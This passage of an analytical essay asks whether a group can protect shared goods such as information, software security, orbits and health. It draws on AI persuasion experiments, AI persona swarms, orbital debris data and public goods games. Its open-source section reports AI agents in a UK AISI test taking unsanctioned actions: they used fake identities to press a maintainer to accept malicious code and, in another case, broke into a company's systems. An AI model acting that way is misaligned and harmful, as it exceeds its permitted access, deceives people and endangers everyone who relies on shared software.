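Checking individual claims may do little if a persuader can produce them faster than anyone can check them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The figures below are shifts in agreement relative to that group.

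| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, they could also practise against the AI that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

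AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It sent nearly 300 words at a time almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether participants thought their partner had made things up, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

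When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation, while most people ignore strangers who message them about politics. A single chat will therefore rarely change public opinion. But a chatbot has hundreds of chances a year to persuade someone who talks to it every day, and nobody has yet measured the effect of such repeated conversations.

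Even a small lasting effect can matter, because an election is decided by a threshold. Suppose a referendum stands at 51% to 49%, and a group with a tenth of the voters, spread evenly over both sides, has shut itself off from all persuasion. If a campaign moves 2% of the remaining voters from the majority to the minority, 1.8% of the total vote changes sides and the result becomes 49.2% to 50.8%. The group has to live under that result like everyone else.

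The group could campaign too. If ten equal groups all run AI persuaders, each may keep roughly a tenth of the influence over public opinion, as the share argument implies. But if each group finds that a stream of unchecked claims takes fewer resources than other ways of persuading people, the public becomes worse informed while every group's share of influence stays the same.

The accuracy of persuaders' claims depends partly on the people who build their AI systems. Some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that used specific evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just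 as large two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims true. But as Hackenburg and colleagues note, other research has found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so its effect depends largely on what its operator wants.

### Coordinated AI personas

People also decide what to believe by looking at what others seem to believe. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could run many AI agents that work together while posing as separate people. Each agent would imitate ordinary social behaviour and adapt to the responses it got.

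Suppose 200 real people discuss a law on a forum, 80 for it and 120 against. An operator adds 100 invented supporters. Support now appears to be 60% (180 of 300), though nobody has changed their mind. Some opponents may stop arguing because they think they have lost, and a politician who reads the forum may also think they have lost. A member who knows which accounts are fake can see that real support is 40%, but she still has to deal with people who may believe it is 60%.

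Schroeder and colleagues describe a threat that is still emerging, and do not report a trial of such a swarm. They say its eventual impact is "not predetermined". *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses Mali and Ethiopia to illustrate how AI-enabled influence operations could interact with political conflict. But it also calls the full capabilities of swarms "emerging rather than entrenched".

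A forum could stop most such swarms by making every user prove they are a real and distinct person. But this would drive away people who contribute only because they can stay anonymous. The Wikimedia Foundation already regards laws that make websites verify their users' age or identity as a serious threat to its contributors' privacy. A government that requires such proof to protect public debate may therefore reduce the supply of open knowledge.

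### Persuasion in Christiano's argument

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and two of them concern persuasion. The fifth failure, persuasion as fragility, follows from intent alignment itself. If an opponent changes what the owner wants, a faithful AI system will carry out the new wishes, so the opponent doesn't have to break the system or steal the assets it manages. The owner keeps the same share of resources, but that share now serves the opponent's purposes.

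Even slow persuasion would be enough to shift much of a group's wealth. If the members are equally rich, and an opponent wins over 1% of the remaining loyal members each year and none of them change back, then about 40% of the group's wealth will serve the opponent after 50 years. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of persuasion fade rapidly, which suggests that the opponent would have to keep talking to people for a long time.

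People could protect themselves by avoiding contact with anyone who might manipulate them, except under very controlled conditions. Christiano thought that many would refuse to do so. People may accept physical separation from something dangerous fairly readily, but giving up free conversation with other people is a much greater loss. A person who talks only to trusted friends is also still exposed to whatever has persuaded those friends.

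The sixth failure is asymmetric persuasion. The human groups can match the influence an unaligned AI gains through persuasion only if they can persuade people as effectively as it can. They might not be able to, because some aims attract support more easily than others, and a human group may refuse to lie or exploit loneliness, while an unaligned AI can use whatever works. The AI can also persuade humans to change their goals, but humans may be unable to persuade it to change its own.

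The experiments only partly support this worry. True claims persuaded about as well as false ones. A liar avoids the work of finding out what is true, but capable AI makes that work easy. The asymmetry would be more serious if the human groups forbade their systems to persuade anyone, because opponents without such a rule could then persuade people unopposed.

### Where a group can draw a boundary

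It is easier to exclude people from a healthy information ecosystem than from a stable climate. Publishers can already restrict access to new knowledge, and the shift from public forums to private chatbots makes exclusion easier. Signals can be reliable within a limited circle, such as a profession that accepts only signed documents, even while the public outside it believes nothing it sees. A rich group can secure a good deal of both new knowledge and reliable signals for itself.

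Other people's beliefs affect a group only to the extent that the group depends on those people. A self-sufficient community on a remote island could ignore a rumour that ruined banks elsewhere. Few groups with a tenth of the world's resources could do the same, because most of their wealth would be shares, bonds and land titles, which have value only while courts and governments uphold them. Where governments answer to voters, a majority persuaded to do so can tax or seize those assets, however well informed their owners are.

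## Which other threatened goods are of this kind

A land title is only as good as the courts behind it, but while they uphold it, the owner can keep the wheat she grows. She cannot keep a private supply of peace, or of antibiotics that still work. Three questions help to sort the goods that AI may threaten:

1. Can an owner fence the good at reasonable cost?
2. Does its level depend on what everyone else does?
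3. Can one other party ruin it alone?

A good is divisible if an owner can fence it off and other people can neither wear it down nor ruin it. A group that keeps its share of resources can then keep its portion of the good. A good that nobody can fence off is shared. If its level depends on everyone, as with the climate, one group's restraint changes it only slightly. If a single party can ruin it, as with the biosphere, even a large majority has to find and stop that party to protect it.

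| Good | Can an owner fence it? | Does it depend on everyone else? | Can one party ruin it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and internet security | Its own network, but not the code it shares | Yes | Sometimes, through a widely used component | Mostly shared |
| Usable orbits | No | Yes | Yes, by blowing up satellites | Shared |
| Effectiveness of antibiotics | No | Yes | Not quickly, though resistance can start in one country | Shared |
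| Absence of great-power war | No | Mostly on the great powers | Yes, any of them can start one | Shared |
| Fresh water | A reservoir, yes; a river or aquifer, hardly | For rivers and aquifers | Locally, from upstream | Mixed |
| Food | Yes | For its price, and through the climate | Rarely | Divisible |
| Housing | Yes | Mainly for its price | No | Divisible |
| Medical care | Yes, except against epidemics | Partly | Rarely | Mostly divisible |
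| Compute | Yes | Mainly for its price | Not once the owner has the chips | Divisible |

A group can have its own supply of antibiotics, but it shares their effectiveness with everyone else who uses them. Each course of treatment kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, and travellers carry those across borders. A group could buy all the pills it wanted and still find that they had stopped working. It could do more by inventing new drugs, and AI may make that cheaper, but the new drugs will also lose their effectiveness if people overuse them.

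Whether fresh water is a good of this kind depends on its use. Desalinating sea water costs very roughly $0.50 a cubic metre, so a rich group can easily secure its own drinking water. But growing a kilogram of wheat takes more than a cubic metre, and the wheat sells for about $0.25. To water its crops, a group therefore still needs rain or a river that its neighbours have not emptied.

The share argument works best for food, housing, medical care and compute. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a danger that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, but a group that has kept a tenth of the world's wealth can bid too. But all four goods depend on shared goods. Harvests need a tolerable climate, surgeons need antibiotics that work, and a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would cut off the supply of new compute.

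### Code that everyone reuses

Almost every program contains code that its makers did not write. Programmers reuse free open-source components for common jobs such as encrypting a connection, and volunteers maintain many of these components. In 2014 researchers found a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large part of the world's web servers. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

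Suppose that 1,000 equal firms rely on one component and that a serious flaw would cost each of them $1 million. A yearly audit costing $5 million would cut the yearly chance of such a flaw from 10% to 2%. That would save each firm $80,000 a year on average, or $80 million in total. No single firm would pay for the audit, but a group that owned a tenth of the firms would save $8 million and might well pay for it. Something like this happened after Heartbleed, when several large technology companies set up a common fund for neglected components.

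Securing one component is much easier than securing everything a firm uses. A product may contain 500 components, many of which change every few weeks. If the firm audits 400 of them, it may find most of the accidental flaws, but an attacker can choose one of the other 100. Repairs also have to reach everyone who runs the old version, including the firm's suppliers and customers, so installing a repair is closer to a weakest-link good, even though writing it is close to a best-shot one. The firm could instead freeze its own copy of each component and maintain it privately, which would avoid other people's new mistakes but also lose their repairs.

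In July 2026, AI agents put this system under pressure during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents using seven models were given a cyber-security challenge. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

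The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge in the intended way. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own. According to DHInsights, Meta admitted in early August that one of its models had also broken into another company's systems during testing.

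By refusing, the maintainer protected everyone who used the project, including firms that had paid nothing towards its security. If the maintainer had given in, even firms with excellent security departments might have installed the malicious code in a routine update. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

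Humans have used the same method. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer. AI agents could do this to hundreds of projects at once. They could also help defenders. A group with a tenth of the world's compute could have its agents check every update to thousands of components and publish what they found, but the group would still need maintainers to accept fixes and users to install them.

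### Debris and data centres in orbit

Satellite operators can't keep other objects out of the space their satellites fly through. Objects in low Earth orbit, which extends to about 2,000 km above the ground, typically collide at around 10 km a second. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counts about 15,800 working satellites and estimates that 1.5 million pieces of debris between 1 and 10 cm across orbit the Earth. Most of these pieces are too small to track but large enough to disable a satellite.

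A collision in orbit can produce thousands of fragments, which may then hit other satellites and produce more. Engineers call this chain reaction the Kessler syndrome. Air drag clears the lowest orbits within years, but fragments higher up can stay for centuries. ESA (2025) warned that debris would keep increasing even if nobody launched anything again, because break-ups add fragments faster than drag removes them.

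One party can do lasting damage to low Earth orbit. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a missile test, which increased the catalogued debris in low orbit by about 25%, according to Hindustan Times' *46,590 tracked objects, another 1.2 million we can't see*. About 2,100 of the pieces are still in orbit, according to *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026). A war could do far more damage. In a model from *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a single nuclear explosion disables nearly all low-orbit satellites within weeks.

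Ordinary use also raises the risk for everyone. If ten operators each have 1,000 satellites in the same altitude band, about 50 million pairs of satellites could collide. If one operator adds another 1,000, the number of pairs rises by 21%, and most of the new pairs include another operator's satellite.

Operators steer around most of these dangers, and they depend on steering more than they used to. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated how soon two satellites would pass within 10 metres of each other if all steering stopped. The expected time was 164 days in 2018 and 5.5 days in June 2025, so the risk of such a pass during a single day without control rose from 0.6% to 17%. An actual collision might take longer.

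Steering may also work less well as debris accumulates, because a satellite can deal with only so many approaching objects at once. Gopalan and Honnappa included this limit in a model and found that the same launch rate can lead to either of two stable states, with little debris or a lot. In one version, debris jumps to the higher level once the launch rate passes a tipping point, and operators then have to cut launches by 26% to bring it down again. The jump is delayed, so an orbit can look clean when the launch rate is already too high.

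Companies now want to put AI data centres into these orbits, where sunlight is plentiful and there are no local residents to object. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised the rocket company SpaceX to deploy a million data-centre satellites, more than 60 times the number of satellites working today. SpaceX aims to launch the first of them, under the name Starmind, in the third quarter of 2027, according to *Green light for Starmind* (Wall, 2026). Among its rivals, Google launched a test satellite in October and China launched one in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC approves Elon Musk's 1-million-satellite 'Starmind' orbital data center plan*.

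Starmind may never come close to its full size of a million satellites. The astrophysicist Adam Becker calls it "a fantasy" in KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), partly because it is hard to get rid of heat in a vacuum. If the satellites last five years and each rocket carries 60, as with SpaceX's next internet satellites, the company would need about nine launches a day just to replace the old ones.

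But far smaller constellations could also cause problems. In *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, Lewis (2026) estimated how many satellites a constellation can maintain before fragments from its own break-ups start to accumulate. He treated each of 16 constellations as alone in a clean orbit and assumed good steering and disposal for most of them. After he adjusted some of the designs, nine exceeded a limit. For six of these, including Starmind, the model predicts that fragments would increase without end, though this could take a very long time. Size alone was a poor predictor, since a constellation of 528 satellites exceeded a limit and one of 15,000 did not.

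Lewis assessed Starmind before its approval. SpaceX had applied for altitudes of up to 2,000 km, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), while New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives a maximum of about 1,000 km for the approved plan. The lower altitude should help, because drag clears lower orbits faster. The FCC found the plan consistent with its debris rules, but Lewis objects that regulators usually judge the risk from a single satellite and neglect the total. In his model, two Eutelsat constellations each stay below the limit for endless debris growth but together exceed it.

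Orbital debris can be only partly cleaned up. According to Gopalan and Honnappa, nobody had removed a piece of debris from orbit as of 2026, and the missions closest to doing so cost around $100 million each. At that price, a group with a tenth of world output could remove 1,000 dead satellites and rocket stages for less than 1% of one year's income. But it would need permission from the countries that launched them, which keep their rights over these objects under the Outer Space Treaty. None of the planned missions can collect fragments, which are far more numerous.

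### How goods change category

Until the 1870s, farmers on the American Great Plains had too little timber to fence out other people's cattle. Barbed wire then made fences cheap, and much of the open range became private pasture. New Zealand did something similar for fish in 1986 by dividing the permitted catch into quotas that companies could buy and sell. A company with a tenth of the quota for a species may take a tenth of the permitted catch, so its share of resources now secures a share of the fish, which nobody could reserve before.

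Use of orbits could also be metered. Gopalan and Honnappa propose letting the number of fragments determine how many launches to allow. Operators need not lose much, because in their model more launches can mean fewer completed missions. The economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated in 2020 that a yearly fee rising to about $235,000 per satellite by 2040 would more than quadruple the long-run value of the satellite industry.

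Suppose governments limit an altitude band to 10,000 satellites and auction the places. A group with a tenth of the world's wealth can buy 1,000 places, which will be safe from overcrowding as long as everyone respects the limit. But every place loses value if an outsider launches another 5,000 satellites, and one missile test could make the whole band unusable. Permits can therefore prevent ordinary overuse, but they offer little protection against sabotage, because a saboteur can act without one.

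The details of a property right also matter. A company with a 20-year patent on a new antibiotic has a reason to sell as much as it can before the patent expires, although slower use would keep the drug effective for longer. England's health service has tried to correct this by paying the makers of some antibiotics a fixed yearly fee, regardless of how much its doctors prescribe.

Technology can also make a divisible good harder for each owner to protect. When farmers raised water by hand or with windmills, none of them could take much from beneath a neighbour's land. With powerful pumps, one farmer can lower the water table for everyone nearby, and the neighbours cannot prevent this by fencing their own wells. Shared software has had a similar effect on medical care. In 2024, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments. Hospitals and pharmacies across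 the United States had trouble billing insurers for weeks, although their buildings, staff and medicines were untouched.

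## Buying a private substitute

A group can't own a tenth of a stable climate. The best practical reply to the argument about shared goods is that the group may still be able to buy a private substitute, something excludable that protects its own members when the shared good fails. For example, a farmer whose neighbours have pumped the aquifer dry can still have water delivered by lorry.

Ryan Greenblatt, who defended the share argument against *Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that this could be unpleasant. In a later discussion he granted that people might in principle have to stay in a "biobunker" and limit their exposure to ideas from outside. Christiano has considered the more drastic measure of storing humans and reviving them later. In both cases people would give up much of their present lives to keep their influence over the distant future.

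### The affordability condition

Let *W* be the world's wealth and *s* the group's share of it. Protecting *n* members costs a fixed amount *F*, for things like design and factories, plus *c* for each person. The group can afford this if:

*sW* ≥ *F* + *cn*

The left side is the group's wealth in absolute terms, so a hundredth of a much richer world may buy enough when a tenth of a poor world does not. Dividing by *W* gives the smallest sufficient share, (*F* + *cn*)/*W*, which falls as the world gets richer if the costs stay the same.

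Suppose a shelter costs $1 trillion to develop, plus $100,000 per place. The world's wealth is roughly $500 trillion, and its population is about 8.2 billion.

| Members to protect | Total cost | Share of world wealth needed today | Share needed after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.1 trillion | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 100 million | $11 trillion | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 820 million (a tenth of humanity) | $83 trillion | 17% | 1.7% |
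| Everyone | $821 trillion | 164% | 16% |

A group with a tenth of the world's wealth and a tenth of its people has $50 trillion, enough to buy shelters for about 490 million of its 820 million members. If it keeps its share, it can afford shelters for all of them once the world's wealth has grown by 66%. That would take about 17 years at 3% a year, but only about nine months if wealth doubled every year. After tenfold growth, the group could still afford the shelters if its share fell to 2%.

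Fast growth therefore greatly strengthens the reply, but these figures assume that the group spends everything it owns. If it were willing to spend only a tenth of its wealth, it would have to wait until the world was nearly 17 times as rich as today. The condition is also much easier for small, rich groups to meet. If a million people owned that same tenth of the world's wealth, protecting themselves would take about 2% of their wealth.

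Costs may also change. If shelters need land or energy that AI companies also want, competition could raise *c* as fast as growth raises *W*. The group would then get richer every year without getting closer to affording its shelters. Robots that build shelters cheaply would tend to lower *c*.

### What protection has cost so far

Prices vary enormously, mostly because some substitutes replace much more than others.

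| Substitute | Rough cost | People served | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | $3 billion a year for NASA alone | Usually 7 | Over $400 million a year |
| Biosphere 2, a sealed habitat in Arizona | $200 million to design and build | 8 for two years | $25 million |
| Venice's flood barrier | €6 billion | About 50,000 in the historic city, plus other lagoon towns | Up to €120,000 |
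| Air conditioner for one room | $300 | 2 | $150 |
| Air purifier with a fine filter | $200 | 2 | $100 |

The space station's crew recycle their water but still need cargo ships to bring them food. NASA has never tried to grow most of a crew's diet, as Discover's *Life Under the Bubble* points out.

Biosphere 2 was a more complete attempt to copy the natural world. From 1991 to 1993, eight people lived in a glass complex of 1.27 hectares with its own farm, rainforest and coral reef. Over 16 months, the oxygen in their air fell from 20.9% to 14.5%, which is about as much as people get at an altitude of 4,000 metres. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows explained that the farm's soil contained so much organic matter that it used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide, which reacted with the building's concrete. The managers had to pump in more oxygen.

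The farm did better. *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* (Silverstone and Nelson, 1996) reports that the farm's 2,000 square metres of crops supplied about 80% of the crew's nutritional needs. But the crew were often hungry and lost an average of 16% of their weight. Nearly all the pollinating insects died, cockroaches flourished, and the crew split into two factions that barely spoke to each other.

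A second crew grew all its own food in 1994 and needed no extra oxygen, so some of these problems probably arose because the system was still a prototype. That mission ended after about six months, during a dispute over who should run the project. At $25 million a place, a group with $50 trillion could house 2 million people, or about one in 400 of its 820 million members. The $100,000 shelter in the example would have to be built for 1/250 of that $25 million.

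### Substitutes for a stable climate

Air conditioning is already an effective substitute for cool weather. Alan Barreca and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the effect of very hot days on the American death rate fell by about 75% over the twentieth century, and that home air conditioning explained nearly all of the fall. But it doesn't protect people who work outside, such as roofers and fruit pickers. It also makes the air outside hotter. Francisco Salamanca and colleagues estimated in 2014 that heat from air conditioners raised night-time temperatures by more than 1 °C in some parts of Phoenix, Arizona.

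A sea wall has a high fixed cost but costs almost nothing more for each additional person it protects, so it suits dense cities. Venice's barrier would have cost much the same if a million people lived behind it. Its gates rise from the seabed to keep out high tides. When the gates are up, ships can't pass and the lagoon's salt marshes get no water or sediment from the sea. As the sea rises, the city will have to close the gates more often, which will protect its buildings but harm the lagoon.

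A group could also grow food indoors. At the yields of Biosphere 2's first crew, a full diet takes about 310 square metres per person, so 820 million people would need about 256,000 square kilometres of greenhouses, slightly more than the area of the United Kingdom. A rich group could perhaps find the land, but energy would be harder to supply. Engineering figures put Biosphere 2's peak electricity demand at 2,400 kilowatts, or 300 kilowatts per crew member. For 820 million people, that would be 246 terawatts, about 12 times humanity's current energy use.

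Average demand would be well below the peak, and a plain shelter would need less power than a rainforest kept under glass in a desert. But even a tenth of the peak power would more than double the world's energy use, and the heat would warm the planet for the people outside.

None of these substitutes replaces wild ecosystems. A group could keep seeds, frozen embryos and a few large parks. Biosphere 2's small reef survived with people removing algae by hand and adjusting the water's chemistry, but nobody knows how to do this for a whole ocean.

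### Substitutes for a safe biosphere

Clean indoor air is probably the best value among the substitutes. A good filter removes more than 99.9% of the particles that pass through it. But people also catch diseases outside the home, so they would need filters at work, in schools and on trains, and masks everywhere else.

Islands can protect whole populations. In 1918 American Samoa turned ships away and had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, 2020) compared islands by population, location, resources and society, and ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

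New Zealand showed that a modern country could isolate itself from a pandemic for a while. It closed its border to most travellers in March 2020 and had very few Covid-19 deaths before most of its adults were vaccinated. But the closure also restricted its own citizens, and thousands of those abroad had to compete for quarantine rooms before they could come home. The isolation also worked partly because people elsewhere kept working, including those at the foreign companies that developed and made the vaccine New Zealand depended on.

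The chance that quarantine fails grows with every arrival. If one traveller in a thousand brings a disease through undetected, 20 arrivals create a 2% chance of an outbreak, and 200 create an 18% chance. An island that wants to stay safe for years must either let in very few people or test them extremely well.

A bunker offers tighter isolation, but its occupants have to be inside before the disease reaches them. If an outbreak spreads unnoticed for weeks, people who enter the bunker only after it is detected may already be infected. Some people would therefore have to live there all the time, or take turns with long quarantines between shifts.

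Research on refuges mostly aims instead to keep enough people alive for humanity to recover. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra favour sites that could support themselves for long periods, perhaps underground or underwater. Nick Beckstead was more sceptical in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), partly because submarines, existing bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. A refuge for a few thousand people might save the species, but it would leave out almost all of a group of 820 million.

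Mirror bacteria would be a harder test of private protection than influenza, because survivors might have to live for generations on food grown in sealed greenhouses. Filtered air would protect them from infection, but they still couldn't safely use the countryside.

### Substitutes for a healthy information ecosystem

A group could protect its members from manipulation by having an AI system read everything first and pass on only what is honest. Suppose 1,000 manipulative messages and 1,000 honest but unfamiliar arguments arrive from outside, and the filter blocks 99% of the manipulative messages and 20% of the honest arguments. Members would then receive 10 manipulative messages and 800 honest arguments, a great improvement on the unfiltered supply.

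The problem is the 200 honest arguments that the members never see. A sound argument that the group is badly wrong about something looks a lot like an attempt to manipulate it, so the filter may be most likely to block the criticism that the group needs most. Members who read only what gets through also can't easily tell if somebody has tampered with the filter. To compare its choices with those of other filters, they would have to let in some of what it rejects.

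Since friends can pass on a persuader's message, strict protection also means vetting conversations. A group might accept this during a month-long emergency, but over decades it would probably lose members or stop being the kind of group they wanted to protect.

### Outside supplies and peace

Even a well-sealed habitat needs spare parts. Biosphere 2 ran on generators that burned fossil fuel from outside, and a lorry could bring oxygen when the crew ran short. If every farm and factory outside had failed, the habitat would have failed soon after. A group with a tenth of the world's resources could put mines, chip factories and robots inside its own borders, which would make it far less dependent on outsiders than Biosphere 2's crew of eight. But that would raise the fixed cost *F* enormously, because a chip factory alone can cost $20 billion and relies on thousands of suppliers.

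Storing people reduces what they need but makes them completely dependent on whoever looks after them. In the 1970s, nine frozen bodies thawed in a vault in Chatsworth, California, after the organisation that kept them ran out of money. Nobody has yet revived a frozen human. Even if revival became possible, the frozen people's AI systems would still have to keep the freezers running and the building safe, perhaps for centuries.

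Safety from attack depends on the group's share as well as on its absolute wealth. Suppose that outsiders, who own (1 − *s*)*W*, spend 1% of their wealth on breaking in, and that stopping them costs five times what they spend. The condition becomes:

*sW* ≥ *F* + *cn* + 0.05(1 − *s*)*W*

Growth makes *F* and *cn* small relative to *W*, but the cost of defence grows with the outsiders' wealth, so the group needs a share of at least 4.8% however rich the world becomes. A group that let its share fall to 2%, as in the earlier example, could pay for its shelters but couldn't hold them against a determined attack. If the outsiders had no wish to break in, the group wouldn't have to pay for defence.

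Japan is a rough example. From the 1630s its rulers kept out nearly all Europeans except Dutch traders, whom they confined to a small island at Nagasaki. The country had about two centuries of peace but fell behind industrialising countries in military technology, and American warships forced it to begin opening its ports in 1854.

Some threats would get through any shelter. Greenblatt gives the example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. If it is possible, someone with few resources might be able to start it unless others policed them everywhere.

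### Effects on the people outside

Private substitutes may also make shared goods scarcer. In the earlier model, a rich group with 28 units of wealth pays for all 14 units of the shared good, and nine poorer groups with 8 units each pay nothing. Now suppose only the rich group can buy a private substitute that protects it just as well for 0.9 units of wealth instead of 1.

| | Before the substitute | After the substitute |
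|---|---|---|
| Level of the shared good | 14 | 7.2 |
| Rich group's private use × its protection | 196 | 330 |
| Each poorer group's private use × its protection | 112 | 52 |

The rich group stops contributing and buys about 12 units of the substitute. The poorer groups start contributing, but they can replace only about half of what they lost. The rich group benefits from their contributions as well as its own substitute, so it ends up far better off.

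The outcome is worse if every group can buy the substitute. With ten equal groups of 10 units each, every group buys the substitute because it is cheaper, and none contributes to the shared good. Each group's product falls from 82.6 to 27.8, because a unit of the substitute protects only one group, while a unit of the shared good protected all ten. The groups would gain from having the substitute only if it cost less than about 0.3 units.

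In the model, the private substitute is as good as the shared good, but this is rarely true. People with a bunker would usually still prefer not to need it, which gives them some reason to keep paying for safety outside. In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames stank of sewage, and staff at the Houses of Parliament soaked the curtains in chloride of lime to keep out the smell. The curtains didn't help much, and Parliament took only 18 days to pass a law to finance new sewers for London. It might have taken longer if its members had been able to keep out the smell.

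The sociologist Andrew Szasz argued in *Shopping Our Way to Safety* (2007) that people who buy bottled water and organic food feel protected from pollution and so put less pressure on governments to reduce it. It is hard to say how much a bunker would weaken its owner's interest in preventing pandemics, but the owner's money and political influence could matter a good deal to everyone else.

Wackernagel and Raven (2025), in *It Is Not Climate Denial But Adaptation Denial That Holds Us Back*, take the opposite view. They complain that climate campaigners play down adaptation and even deride it as "bunker mentality". They consider free-riding a minor part of the problem. The less others prepare for a hotter world with fewer resources, the more each city or company gains by preparing. A major way to prepare is to use fewer resources, especially fossil fuels, so self-protection would reduce emissions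 without any treaty. It would also make climate change harder to deny, since people who prepare for a threat have accepted that it exists.

This is true of some kinds of protection. A well-insulated house stays cool in a heatwave and burns less fuel in winter. Air filters in a shop protect its customers as well as its owner, and if most buildings had them, an attacker would have less to gain by releasing a pathogen. It is not true of an air conditioner that runs on coal power, or a sealed habitat that uses as much energy as Biosphere 2. Wackernagel and Raven admit that self-interested measures may not be enough to reverse the broader trend. An owner who insulates a house to save money will stop when the next layer costs more than the fuel it saves, even if its benefit to the world as a whole would still exceed its cost.

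## Whether separate owners pay for shared goods

The model of separate contributions predicts that a householder will stop insulating at that point, but real people are often more generous, at least at first. The standard laboratory test is the public goods game, in which each of four players gets 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot gives each player 0.4 tokens, so a player who contributes one loses 0.6 while the other three gain 1.2 between them. Players who care only about their own earnings should contribute nothing. All four would then finish with 20 tokens, when they could each have had 32 by contributing everything.

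### What people do in the laboratory

In public goods experiments, people usually begin by contributing 40 to 60% of their tokens, according to John Ledyard's 1995 survey. Contributions then fall from round to round, and after ten rounds many players give nothing. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found a likely reason in 2001. About half of their participants were willing to give if others did, but tended to give a little less than the others. Nearly a third gave nothing whatever the others did. In a group with this mixture, contributions fall even though most members would like to cooperate.

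Penalties can reverse the decline. In 2000 Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce the earnings of anyone in their group, and contributions in groups that stayed together rose close to the maximum. In short games, the cost of punishment can use up most of the gains from the extra contributions, though Gächter and colleagues later found that the gains outweighed the cost over 50 rounds. When Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran the game in 16 cities, players in some of them punished generous contributors as well as stingy ones. With punishment available, the average contribution was about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens.

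People may even choose to join groups with such rules. Özgür Gürerk and colleagues (2006) let players choose, in every round, between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and a group that did not. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, and about 93% did by the end. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which later gave AI agents the same choice, reports that the human players under sanctions contributed an average of 18.3 tokens out of 20.

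Unequal wealth can make cooperation harder. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues (2011) had groups of six try to collect €120 to avert a simulated disaster. Five of ten groups succeeded when everyone had the same amount of money, but only two of ten did when half the players had €40 left and the other half had €28. When players could announce what they intended to give, six of ten unequal groups succeeded. The samples are small, but the results conflict with the earlier model, in which concentrated wealth helped because one group was rich enough to pay for everything. Nobody in the experiment was that rich, and groups tended to succeed only if the richer players gave more from early on.

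### A climate game with 540 students

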